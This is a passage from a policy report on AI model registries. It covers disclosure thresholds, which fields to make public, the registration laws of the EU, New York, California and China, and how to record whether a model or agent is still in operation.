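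*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) examines thresholds that move with the frontier. Its median forecasts suggest that a rule covering models trained with at least a tenth of the computation of the largest run so far would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 models, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. Such a rule would keep the workload manageable, but a model could drop below the threshold while thousands of businesses still used it. A registry with a moving threshold should therefore keep old entries open as long as the models remain in use.

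Governments have been slow to change their computation thresholds. France and Germany pushed the EU to raise its threshold to ease the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption that their model is risky. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The think tank CERRE (2025) objects to the whole approach because a single computation threshold departs from the law's original technology-neutral design.

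A poor threshold does less damage in a registry than in a law that imposes heavy duties. A threshold that is too low makes some developers fill in an unnecessary form, while one that is too high may leave the regulator unaware of a dangerous model. It therefore makes sense to set the threshold fairly low and let the registry's keeper add a smaller model when its test results are concerning.

### Which fields should be public?

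Both founding proposals would keep most of the registry secret. In her 2026 paper, Hadfield explains that the registry is meant to make AI "legible" to the state, so that officials know what exists and who is responsible for it. She thinks officials could see the entries without publishing them, as tax authorities do with company accounts. Other laws could still require public disclosure.

McKernon and colleagues give several reasons for secrecy. Competitors could learn from a model's architecture or the amount of data behind it. Criminals could use test results to find out which dangerous tasks a model can perform and how to get past its safeguards. Publication could also encourage companies to race one another and neglect safety. Finally, a confidential registry would be quicker to set up and meet less resistance from AI companies, though this last reason is political and does not show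 that secrecy is better for anyone else.

*Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah* argues for openness by comparing AI with the stock market. After the crash of 1929, the US Congress made listed companies publish their important risks, which the paper credits with turning private knowledge into facts that outsiders can verify. The same could apply to a model registry. An outside researcher might notice an error in a developer's description of its model, but only if the description were public. Hadfield herself notes that academics cannot reproduce the largest models to study them. Secrecy also makes it hard to hold the registry's keeper to account, since nobody outside government would know if officials had ignored a warning.

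Some information is safest left out of the registry, because governments also fail to keep secrets. McKernon and colleagues mention the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records.

These arguments apply to different fields, so they do not force a choice between an open registry and a closed one. A reasonable division would be:

| Who should see it | Fields | Reason |
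|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Developer's name and contact; model and version; status and its date; licence; plain statement of functions | Customers need these facts, and developers publish most of them anyway |
| Everyone in summary, the regulator in full | Training computation, as a range; types of data; which tests the developer ran, and the main results | Outsiders can challenge the claims without getting instructions for misuse |
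| The regulator only | Exact size; architecture; detailed results on dangerous abilities; security measures; computing capacity | Competitors or attackers could exploit them |
| Nobody, because the registry does not hold it | Weights; training data; locations of data centres | A leak could do great harm |

McKernon and colleagues would make far less information public than this. The second row is the hardest to settle because a summary of test results may be too vague to help researchers, or detailed enough to help criminals choose a model.

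Hadfield reaches the opposite conclusion about AI agents. She would list them in a public register, because someone who has a contract with an agent, or has been harmed by one, must be able to find out whom to sue. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Werbach, with two levels. Basic registration would give an agent only an identifier. Standard registration would also record its function, its responsible deployer, the data it may access and how much it may do on its own, and deployers would receive legal protections in return. An agent's permissions may be more useful to record than the size of its model, because even a modest model can do serious damage with access to a bank account.

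### Burden, staff and the road to licensing

The most immediate objection is the cost of compliance. Hadfield replies that developers would only have to disclose what they know, not run tests or meet standards, and that a well-run company should already have this information. McKernon and colleagues chose reviews twice a year instead of the quarterly reports the US Commerce Department had proposed, because they thought quarterly reports would add work without revealing much more about safety. They also want national registries to ask for similar information, so that developers can reuse their answers or one country can accept another's registration. But their list is long for a system they call minimal. A large laboratory could fill it in easily, but a start-up might struggle to describe its security measures and monitoring in such detail.

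Governments may find the work harder than companies do. Guha and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States take government jobs, and that federal agencies struggled even to list their own uses of AI. McKernon and colleagues answer that running a registry is a good way for a government to build expertise, so they advise against contracting it out. This may be true in the long run, but in its first years the registry would receive technical claims that few of its staff could check.

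The threshold in Hadfield's proposal marks the point where governments no longer know what companies are building, so nobody has to agree on where the danger begins. She always expected the threshold to change. This answers the complaint that thresholds quickly become outdated, but only if someone does update it, and the EU's delay suggests that this can take years.

Critics also fear that registration is the first step towards licensing. McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but their paper lists licensing and compulsory off-switches among the policies that a registry could make possible. In 2023, Hadfield and colleagues called registration an important foundation for licensing. Neither proposal creates a licence, because officials would not judge a model before its release, but a later government could add that step more easily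 with a registry in place.

Hadfield's 2026 paper brings the two closer together. Customers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could halt its use by suspending the registration. It might do this, for instance, after another developer discovered a dangerous ability in a similar model. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch" and suggests that software might check a model's registration before each request. This power goes well beyond keeping records, and McKernon and colleagues count it as a feature of licensing. Developers would want to know who could suspend a registration, on what evidence, and how to appeal.

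Guha and colleagues, who include Cuéllar, one of the registry's original proposers, doubt that registration or licensing would solve AI's problems. They put more weight on requiring companies to report harmful incidents. They think a simple register would still be useful after an incident, because it would help officials work out which other models might have the same fault.

Some international proposals would require permission to train certain frontier models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), whose title refers to the UN's nuclear watchdog and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, describes a system in which governments would know about every frontier training run and assess its risks. Only developers that accepted oversight could do potentially risky runs, and access to the newest chips could depend on taking part. The paper argues that the burden would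 be small because only a few companies can train such models, and they do so once or twice a year. The US government has moved away from formal licensing. A 2026 analysis from the Hoover Institution describes a June 2026 executive order under which companies voluntarily share models with federal evaluators, and which cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

Suspension would work best for models that run on the developer's own computers, where the developer can refuse further requests. It would do little about copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a model for its own internal work should have to check the registration. If the business did not have to check, it could keep using a suspended model for years.

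## Registration duties now in law

The registration duties governments have enacted look quite different from the model registry that McKernon and colleagues designed. The European Union registers AI systems in sensitive fields, New York registers the largest developers, and China registers the algorithms behind online services for the public. California has no register and relies on documents that developers publish.

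| Regime | What someone must register | When | Who can see it | What they must update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | High-risk systems; systems whose providers judge them not to be high-risk; public bodies' use of high-risk systems | Before sale or use | Everyone, except for policing and migration | Every item on the form, with no fixed deadline |
| New York | Large frontier developers | By 1 January 2027 | The public gets a list of developers | The whole statement, every two years or sooner after certain changes |
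| California | Nothing | – | – | – |
| China | Algorithms behind services that can influence public opinion | Within ten working days of launch | The public gets names, categories and purposes | Changes within ten working days; closure within twenty |

The benefits tool would need an entry in the EU. It probably would not need one in New York, because the software company does not train frontier models, or in China, because the tool is not an online service for the public.

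### The EU's three forms

Article 71 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to set up and run the database, and Article 49 determines who must register. The duty covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, in fields such as hiring, education, credit, policing and public benefits. The benefits tool is covered because it helps a public authority decide who is eligible for an essential benefit. High-risk AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, does not go into the database. Safety systems for road traffic, electricity, gas and water go into national databases instead, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

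A provider has to register itself and its system before it sells the system or puts it into service. It uses Section A of Annex VIII, which has 13 items in the current version on the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page. They include:

- contact details for the provider and any authorised representative
- the system's trade name and a reference that identifies it unambiguously
- its purpose, the data it uses and how it works, in brief
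- its status
- the EU countries where it is available
- a copy of the declaration that it meets the Act's requirements

Section B is a shorter form for Annex III systems that their providers judge not to be high-risk. Article 6(3) allows this judgement when, for example, a system performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human to assess, but never when the system profiles people. Software that sorted the welfare office's post into housing claims and disability claims might qualify. The benefits tool almost certainly would not, because it scores individual applicants.

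Public bodies that use a high-risk system fill in Section C. They give their contact details, a link to the provider's entry, and a summary of their assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. If they had to assess its effects on data protection, they summarise that assessment too.

Anyone who files one of these forms must keep the information up to date, but Annex VIII sets no deadline for updates. In Sections A and B, providers can use the status item to report that a system is no longer on the market or in service, or that they have recalled it. These labels describe the product as a whole, not any one customer's use of it.

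Section C has no status item. Suppose the welfare office had registered its use of the benefits tool before switching it off in June 2026. The office's address would still be right, the link would still work, and the summary would still match the assessment. The office would therefore have nothing to update, and readers would assume that the tool was still scoring claims. The provider's entry would not show that the office had stopped using it, because the tool would still be on sale to other cities.

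This omission looks like an oversight, because the Act's separate form for companies that test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before release, Annex IX, has an item for the suspension or termination of the test. A similar item in Section C would take a public body very little time to fill in.

Under Article 26, a public body that finds a high-risk system missing from the database must not use it and must tell the provider or distributor. A provider that fails to register a high-risk system risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

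### Policing and migration

Article 71 makes most of the database public and machine-readable. Only the Commission and certain national authorities can access the section for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control.

Even those authorities get less information than the public gets about other systems. A provider's entry in the closed section includes the status item but leaves out how the system works, what data it uses and any certificate. A police force or border agency gives only its own details, those of the person filing, and the link to the provider's entry. The agency does not have to summarise its assessment of effects on fundamental rights.

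Border agencies have good reason to hide how a system detects forged passports, since forgers would study the description. The case for hiding that an agency uses such a system at all seems weaker. A traveller whom the system wrongly flagged could not learn from the database that it exists. Hampshire and Thames Valley police published an entry for their domestic-abuse tool in the British register, so a police force can evidently disclose some information about a system without revealing all of it.

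### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that would have ended registration for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk. Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, rejected this change and kept registration in a simpler form, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The amendments became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and took effect on 27 July 2026, the day Lewis Silkin published *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*.

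The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes registration of these systems as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. The lawmakers nonetheless deleted two items from Section B:

- **Item 7** was a short summary of the provider's grounds for judging the system not to be high-risk.
- **Item 9** was the list of EU countries where the system was available.

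They left the status item in place. Providers must also still state which condition in Article 6(3) they rely on.

The deletions save providers very little work, because they must still write a full assessment before release, which they could summarize, and give it to a national authority on request. Regulators lose more than providers save. A Spanish official looking for doubtful exemptions could have searched the database for systems on sale in Spain and read each provider's reasons. Under the new form, the official sees only the condition the provider chose, has to request the assessments one by one, and cannot tell from an entry whether the system is on sale in Spain.

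Publishing the reasons would also have discouraged providers from giving weak ones. A provider that claims its hiring software performs only a "narrow procedural task" might hesitate to justify that claim if job applicants and competitors could read the justification.

### When EU registration starts

The starting date of the registration duty in Article 49 is hard to determine, but on a literal reading the duty has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. For Annex III systems, the Omnibus postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027, but it does not postpone Section 5, which contains Article 49.

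But registration depends on the postponed sections. Section 1 determines which systems are high-risk and when a provider may judge that its system is not. Section 2 contains the requirements that a provider must declare it has met to complete its entry. Section 3 contains the duties whose breach can lead to a fine for not registering. Registration will therefore probably have little practical force before December 2027, even if the duty, read literally, applies earlier.

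Under the amended Article 111, the rules for high-risk systems apply to a system that was on the market before the starting date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The preamble extends the grace period to later copies of the same type and model, so the software company could keep selling an unchanged benefits tool to new cities in 2029 without registering it.

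These dates give companies a reason to release systems before December 2027 and to avoid redesigning them afterwards. Because of the dates, the database will also have poor coverage for years, even if everyone obeys the law. A resident who searches for the benefits tool in 2028 and finds nothing will not know whether the city uses no such tool, uses an exempt older one, or has broken the rules.

The Commission has put a trial version of the database online. According to its FAQ, a company first registers as a provider and proves its identity, with documents that vary by country, then completes one online form for each system. The FAQ gives no opening date for a full version.

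General-purpose models have a separate procedure under Article 52. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has reached, or will reach, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk and keep it up to date. This list is the closest thing in EU law to a register of frontier models. But Article 52 does not specify what the list must record about each model, so it need not show whether developers still offer the models on it.

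### New York's register of developers

New York registers companies. The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, defines a large frontier developer by two thresholds:

- The company has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total.
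- The company and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

From 1 January 2027, such a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of running the scheme. Because the rule covers development, a company that trains a frontier model in the state has to register even if it never releases the model. McKernon and colleagues would not have required an entry for a model used only internally.

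The disclosure statement must contain:

- the company's identity and every name under which it does business
- the addresses of its main office and of each office in New York
- its larger owners
- the names and contact details of three people, the first of whom handles official inquiries

A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must name only owners of 50% or more, and many public companies have none. A developer that had to name a dozen investors could therefore have to name none after listing its shares on a stock exchange.

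None of the four items identifies a model. The office that runs the register could require this later, because the law lets it decide what else the statement must contain. Until then, the register has the same limits as any other register of developers.

A company must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the frontier model passes to someone else. The statement need not name any model, so if a company with five frontier models sold one, an official comparing the old and new statements might not be able to tell which it had sold. Retiring a model does not by itself require renewal.

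The state must publish a list of the developers that have filed, leaving out the three contacts. The Act does not specify whether the list should include the owners.

The Department of Financial Services runs the scheme through a new office called DIGIT, which opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a week later New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act and other AI safety laws, and that the unit was still hiring.

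After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can charge a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file a statement or to correct false information in one. It can also collect any unpaid contribution to the scheme's costs. A year's delay would cost $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of any company on the register.

The attorney general can seek much larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, when a large developer makes certain false statements, fails to report an incident, fails to publish or send a required document, or violates its own safety framework. The National Law Review treats these penalties as separate from the daily penalty for the disclosure statement. It is not yet clear how strictly the state will act against a company that simply does not register. A state spokesperson declined to give details, The Paypers reported.

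New York will learn most of what it knows about models through other channels. When releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report on its website with the release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. The law does not require the report to include a withdrawal date.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to DIGIT within 72 hours, and large developers must regularly send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The state keeps both kinds of report confidential. From 2028 it will publish anonymised incident totals each year, so outsiders will not be able to link an incident to a particular model.

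### California's published documents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers much the same companies as New York's RAISE Act. The two laws have the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Their requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports are also identical, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California, compared with 72 hours in New York. But California doesn't require companies to file a disclosure statement, and it keeps no list of developers.

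A register adds little for a company that complies, because the company's public safety framework and transparency reports contain far more about its models than New York's disclosure statement does. It is most useful when a company does not comply. If a developer in California publishes nothing, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it is breaking the law or falls below the thresholds. New York's list will not show which is true either, because it includes only companies that have filed. But it will give journalists and rivals one place to check for a missing name, and give officials an address for each company on the list.

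Neither state offers a single list of frontier models. Anyone who wanted one would have to collect the transparency reports from each developer's website and find out separately which models were still available.

### China's filing and cancellation rules

Article 24 of China's provisions on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, sets a deadline for reporting that a service has ended. The provisions apply to algorithms that select, rank or generate what people see online. Providers must file if their services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", a broad phrase for services that can shape opinion or move people to act together.

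Within ten working days of starting the service, a provider must file its name, the type of service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment of security and the text for publication. It must report any later change within ten working days. If it ends the service, it must cancel the filing within twenty working days and make suitable arrangements for the closure.

Under Article 33, the internet authorities must cancel a provider's filing if the provider fails to cancel it, or if the state has shut down the provider's website or revoked its business licence for a serious breach of the law. This helps when a company has dissolved, but officials still have to notice that the service has stopped.

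Later rules extended the filing duty to generative AI. Rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, also apply the duty to companies that supply the underlying technology to others. If the laboratory and the software company jointly offered a chatbot to the Chinese public, both might have to file. Interim measures on generative AI followed in August 2023. They require services that can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment as well as file their algorithms.

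A company may not offer such a service without a filing number, so filing is close to licensing in practice. Algorithm providers must display their number prominently on their website or app, with a link to the published information. This lets users find a service's entry without guessing the product's registered name.

If providers did not cancel the registrations of services they had closed, totals such as the one Pi and colleagues took from the register would include those services. Article 24 sets a deadline for cancellation, but it does not show how often providers meet it.

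Article 24 does not specify whether a cancelled entry stays available to people with old complaints. The EU's status item is better here, because a provider can mark a system as withdrawn and leave the rest of the entry in place.

### Early access in the United States

The US federal government keeps an inventory of the AI its agencies use but has no register of frontier models. It came closest in October 2023, when President Joe Biden ordered companies that trained models using more than 10²⁶ operations to report to the Commerce Department on their training plans, security and safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

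The government relies instead on developers voluntarily giving it early access to their models. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their major new models before and after release. The executive order of June 2026 continues this approach.

An evaluator who tests a model directly may learn more about its abilities than from any registration form, but early access does not create a registry. Companies choose whether to take part, and nobody has to supply a fixed set of facts or keep them current after release. Customers also have no list to search, so if the laboratory withdrew the model inside the benefits tool, the software company could not learn this from the federal arrangement.

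## What "in operation" means for an AI system

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left it in the API, the connection through which other companies' software sends requests to a model (OpenAI, 2026). GPT-4o was therefore retired for ChatGPT subscribers but still active for companies using the API. A registry with a single status field could have recorded only one of these statuses.

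### Six facts behind one word

Someone who asks whether a system is in operation may want to know any of six things:

- whether the law permits people to supply or use it
- whether new customers can get it
- whether existing customers can still use it
- whether a copy is running on some machine
- whether real decisions depend on it
- whether somebody still stores the files needed to run it

Knowing the answer to one question often helps little in answering the others. For example, Google Cloud blocks new access to a stable Gemini model one month before its retirement date, while existing customers can use the model until that date. The first row of this table describes such a model, and the other rows are hypothetical.

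| Case | Permitted | New customers | Existing customers | Running | Real decisions | Stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Gemini model in its last month on Google Cloud | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The benefits tool while its first buyer tests it on old applications | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A model that only its developer's staff use | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
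| A retired model whose developer keeps the files | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| The benefits tool in an office that ignores a court ban | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No two columns have the same answers in every row. The last column is always yes because nobody can run a system without its files, but a developer can store the files for years without running them.

### The labels in use

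Registries and developers have each chosen their own status labels. The White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* sets the labels for the US federal inventory, and the Scottish Government's *Record your AI system* sets Scotland's. The Dutch labels come from the interior ministry's *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024), a consultation draft. The UN General Assembly's *Recommendations on enhancing the practice of States and international intergovernmental organizations* (2008) covers satellites and other space objects. AI developers publish schedules for switching off their models, including Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Google's *Gemini deprecations* and a similar page from OpenAI.

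| List | Status labels | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| EU database, providers' forms | On the market, or in service; no longer on the market or in service; recalled | Supply and use, combined |
| US federal inventory | Pre-deployment; pilot; deployed; retired | An agency's permission or use, combined |
| UN recommendation on space objects | No fixed labels; "any change of status in operations" | Changes, such as an object ceasing to function |
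| Scottish AI Register, guidance | Being considered; in development or testing; in live use | Use, up to the point where it ends |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | In development; in use; out of use | Use by one organisation |
| Anthropic | Active; legacy; deprecated; retired | Availability on platforms Anthropic runs, and whether it supports and recommends the model |
| OpenAI | Active; deprecated; shutdown | Availability through the standard API, and whether OpenAI has announced an end |
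| Google, Gemini API | Deprecated; shut down | Support and availability |

None of these labels shows whether anyone still stores the system. Only the US inventory's labels reflect permission, and that permission is the agency's own authorisation, not whether the use is lawful.

The EU forms published by the European Commission use a single value for "on the market, or in service." If the software company stopped selling the benefits tool while forty cities went on using it, that value would still be correct. Another city that wanted to buy the tool could not tell from the entry that it was no longer for sale.

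The US inventory has a similar problem. OMB counts a use of AI as operational if an agency is actively authorising or using it, so a tool that an agency has approved but nobody uses counts as deployed. "Retired" is broader still, covering anything in the previous year's inventory whose development or use has since stopped. A project that an agency abandoned before launch therefore gets the same label as a tool that scored thousands of people. The inventory has a field for when use began but none for when it ended.

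The Dutch register avoids some of this. Each entry covers one organisation's use of a tool and has separate fields for the months when use began and stopped. Organisations leave the end month empty while they still use the tool. But the field also stays empty if an organisation forgets to record that it has stopped, so readers can't tell from an empty field whether the tool is still in use.

Scotland's guidance sets out which systems public bodies should record and asks them to keep the information up to date, but it does not list retirement as a stage. According to the UK government's page on the register, *Scottish AI Register* (2025), readers can nevertheless follow a system through to retirement "when applicable".

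The UN recommendation concerns changes, so if none is reported, the satellite may be working normally or its owner may never report anything. UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space* describes a model registration form that lists this information under recommended additions, separate from what the Registration Convention requires.

### What developers mean by "retired"

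Developers' labels are more detailed, but each covers a model only on one company's service. Amazon also sells access to Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, where Anthropic's dates do not apply. Amazon uses its own three labels (active, legacy and end-of-life), and its dates may differ from the developer's, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*.

A single company can list different end dates for the same model on different services. For text-embedding-004, which converts text into numbers that software can compare, Google lists 14 January 2026 as the earliest shutdown date on the Gemini API, while Google Cloud lists 1 April 2027 as the retirement date on its own service. Gemini API dates are only the earliest possible ones, so a past date does not prove that a model is off.

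Labels can also change meaning. An early 2026 version of Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defined a deprecated model as one that new customers could no longer get. The current version defines it as one that still works but that Anthropic no longer recommends. A registry entry that copied the word "deprecated" that spring would have changed meaning by the end of the year without anyone editing it.

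OpenAI defines a shutdown as the point when a model stops accepting requests through the standard API. Some developers may still be able to arrange dedicated capacity after that, so a model can be shut down under this definition and still be running.

Registry software can automatically read a model's planned shutdown date if OpenAI has filled in the field. OpenAI also shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same schedule as their base model, so anyone who knows which model a product uses can work out when that model will need replacing.

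### Five hard cases

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. Under Anthropic's definition, a retired model is no longer available and requests to it fail. But *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that all paying subscribers to the Claude app can still use the model, and that developers can request it through the API. The term "retired" therefore describes Anthropic's plans for Opus 3 more accurately than its availability.

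Other retired models may also come back. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving model weights, and it hopes to make past models publicly available again eventually. OpenAI had already restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT after users complained during the GPT-5 release. A registry should record a model's operational status separately from whether its weights are still stored, because a developer can restore a retired model if it has kept the weights, and a thief can steal them.

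An open-weight model is harder to retire. Suppose the laboratory had published the benefits tool's model for anyone to download, then found a fault and removed it from its website. The laboratory could truthfully report that it no longer supplied the model, but not that the model was out of service, because it would have no way to find all the copies. With a label like the EU's, which combines "no longer placed on the market" with "in service", the laboratory would have to give a single answer to both questions.

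The three developers' lifecycle pages track what customers can use, so they would omit a powerful model that its developer uses only internally. Yet staff might depend on that model every day to write much of the company's software, so labeling it "in development" would be misleading.

An agent can also keep running after its project ends. Suppose the welfare office runs a three-month trial of an agent that writes to employers to check applicants' wages. When the trial ends, the manager reports that the agent has been retired, but nobody switches it off, and it writes to more employers every Monday. Its declared status, which is what the responsible party reports, is wrong. An inspector could check the office's logs to establish its observed status, which is what the evidence shows.

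The office could find the agent by checking its usage records. Anthropic lets customers export records of their usage by model and by API key, the code that identifies a customer's software. If a key from a finished project still shows traffic, something is probably still running. The agent would stop if the provider retired its model and requests began to fail. But Google Cloud offers model names that automatically point to the latest stable version, and an agent that used one of these could continue with a model nobody at the office had chosen.

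The welfare office stopped using the benefits tool in June 2026, but the tool's old scores may still affect people's payments. Dutch guidance makes it optional to list algorithms that are out of use. US agencies must list a retired use in one more inventory and may then drop it, but they can't reuse its identifier. An American version of the benefits tool could therefore disappear from the 2027 inventory while someone it flagged in 2024 was still appealing. A retired tool's entry should give the last date on which people can challenge its decisions, and it should stay public at least until then.

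### A workable set of states

A registry could record the six facts separately, but few organisations would keep six fields up to date for every system. Six states would cover most cases if the provider and the deployer each had their own status field.

| State | In the provider's field | In the deployer's field | What moves an entry into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet in operation | No outside customer can use the system | The deployer is buying or testing it, and it affects no real case | The first filing |
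| In operation | At least one outside customer can get it or use it through the provider | Real decisions depend on it, or it can act outside a test | The first customer gets access, or the first real use begins |
| Suspended | The provider has cut off all customers but may restore access | The deployer has stopped using it but may resume | Access or use stops without a final decision |
| Withdrawn | The provider has stopped supplying it, but others have copies that still work | Does not apply | The provider ends supply |
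| Retired | The provider has ended access for good, and nobody outside has a working copy | The deployer has stopped using it for good and has checked that it is off | Final shutdown |
| Unknown | Nobody has confirmed the status on time, or evidence contradicts it | The same | The keeper finds a missed deadline or conflicting evidence |

The provider and the deployer must each report changes to their own field. Only the registry's keeper can set either field to "unknown". Each status needs the date it began and the date someone last confirmed it, for example "in operation since March 2024, confirmed 1 December 2026".

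The provider's field also needs to state briefly who can use the system and any announced end date. Under these rules, Claude Opus 3 is in operation for paying subscribers and approved developers, regardless of Anthropic's label for it. In November 2026, the API version of GPT-4o would have been listed as "in operation until 14 January 2027". Such advance notice matters to businesses that have to test a replacement. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires shorter notice.

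A company that uses its own model internally is both the model's provider and its deployer. The model's provider status would be "not yet in operation", because no customer can get it, and its deployer status would be "in operation". The forgotten agent is also in operation, because it can still send letters. The developer of a withdrawn open-weight model could not change its status to "retired" while other people still had copies.

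A recall needs a reason as well as a status, because customers may have to recheck decisions that a faulty model has already influenced.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, according to an Anthropic chronology quoted by Willison (2026). Three days later, the US government sent the company a letter ordering it to suspend some users' access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also from Anthropic, explains that the company cut off access for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

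Two weeks later the government partly relented and let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* reports that the new letter exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and those organisations. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models.

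The provider's field would have changed as follows:

| Date | Event | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | In operation | In operation |
| 12 June | The order arrives, and Anthropic cuts off all customers | Suspended | Suspended |
| 26 June | The government permits Mythos 5 for certain organisations | Suspended | In operation for those organisations, once the first of them has access |
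| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Suspended | No change |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | In operation | In operation |

Legal permission and availability differed for most of this period. The order did not bar US citizens from using Fable 5, but they could not access it. The controls ended for everyone on 30 June, but the model remained unavailable until the next day. The registry should base a model's status on whether people can access it, because the provider controls access and can confirm it.

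The order belongs in a separate field, with its date, who issued it and whom it covers. The government was applying existing export rules, which, according to Lawfare, it had never before enforced on access to an AI model. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review describes the order as a licence requirement and notes that it is unsettled whether a model's reply to someone abroad counts as an export. A registry clerk could record the order without deciding that question.

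Existing labels would have been a poor fit for the episode. Anthropic has no label for a suspended model, and its deprecation history has no entry for 12 June. The EU's label "recalled" would have wrongly suggested a defective product, and "no longer on the market" would have sounded permanent. The suspension lasted only 19 days, so it could have fallen entirely between two annual US inventories or between two of the twice-yearly reviews that McKernon and colleagues proposed. Even China's limit of ten working days would not have required a report before 26 June.

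### Why "unknown" has to be a state

Suppose a city's register lists 100 tools. This year, offices have confirmed that 60 are in use and 15 are retired, but nobody has replied about the other 25, so the number in use is between 60 and 85. The register will show 85 if its keeper leaves the old "in use" label on the 25 unconfirmed entries, and 60 if the keeper deletes them. Readers would have no reason to doubt either figure.

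The Dutch Algorithm Register has an entry for an algorithm used by Skal, which supervises organic businesses in the Netherlands. The algorithm helps Skal decide how often to inspect each business and what the business pays. The entry lists the algorithm's status as "In use" and was last changed on 3 June 2024. If Skal checked the entry a year later and found it still correct, that date would stay the same, so readers cannot tell whether anyone has checked the entry since.

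If organisations had to confirm their entries by a deadline, the keeper could mark an overdue entry "unknown; last confirmed in operation in June 2024". This would keep the old information and warn readers not to rely on it. The keeper could also use the overdue entries as a list of organisations to contact.

Providers and deployers should not be able to choose "unknown" for systems they control, because they could use it to avoid an awkward answer. The keeper should use it when, for example, an organisation has dissolved or evidence contradicts the declared status. If employers complained about letters from the supposedly retired agent, the keeper could change its status to "unknown" while the welfare office investigated.

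### Why providers and deployers need separate fields

In July 2026 a software company was still selling a benefits tool that a welfare office had switched off. The company's status was "in operation" and the office's was "retired". If they had shared one status field, it would have shown whichever status was filed last.

The reverse is more dangerous. Suppose the software company stops selling and supporting the tool, but another city keeps running a copy on its own server. The provider's status is "withdrawn" and the city's is "in operation". A regulator who saw both fields would know that people still depend on software nobody is repairing.

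When a model is suspended, a registry should alert everyone whose entry links to it and ask them to confirm whether their own systems are still running, rather than automatically changing deployers' statuses to match the provider's. If the benefits tool had used Fable 5 in June 2026, the software company might have moved it to another Anthropic model, since the order affected only two of them, and the welfare office could have carried on scoring applications. If the company had not switched, the tool would have stopped working, but without the registry's check the office's entry would still have had the status "in operation".

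## The United Nations register of space objects

Governments have reported their satellites to the United Nations since 1962. Many of those satellites have since stopped working or changed owners, so the register provides decades of evidence on how well such records stay accurate. Outsiders can also check the register by tracking satellites with radar and telescopes, but they can't observe deployed AI systems this way.

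### How a satellite gets an entry

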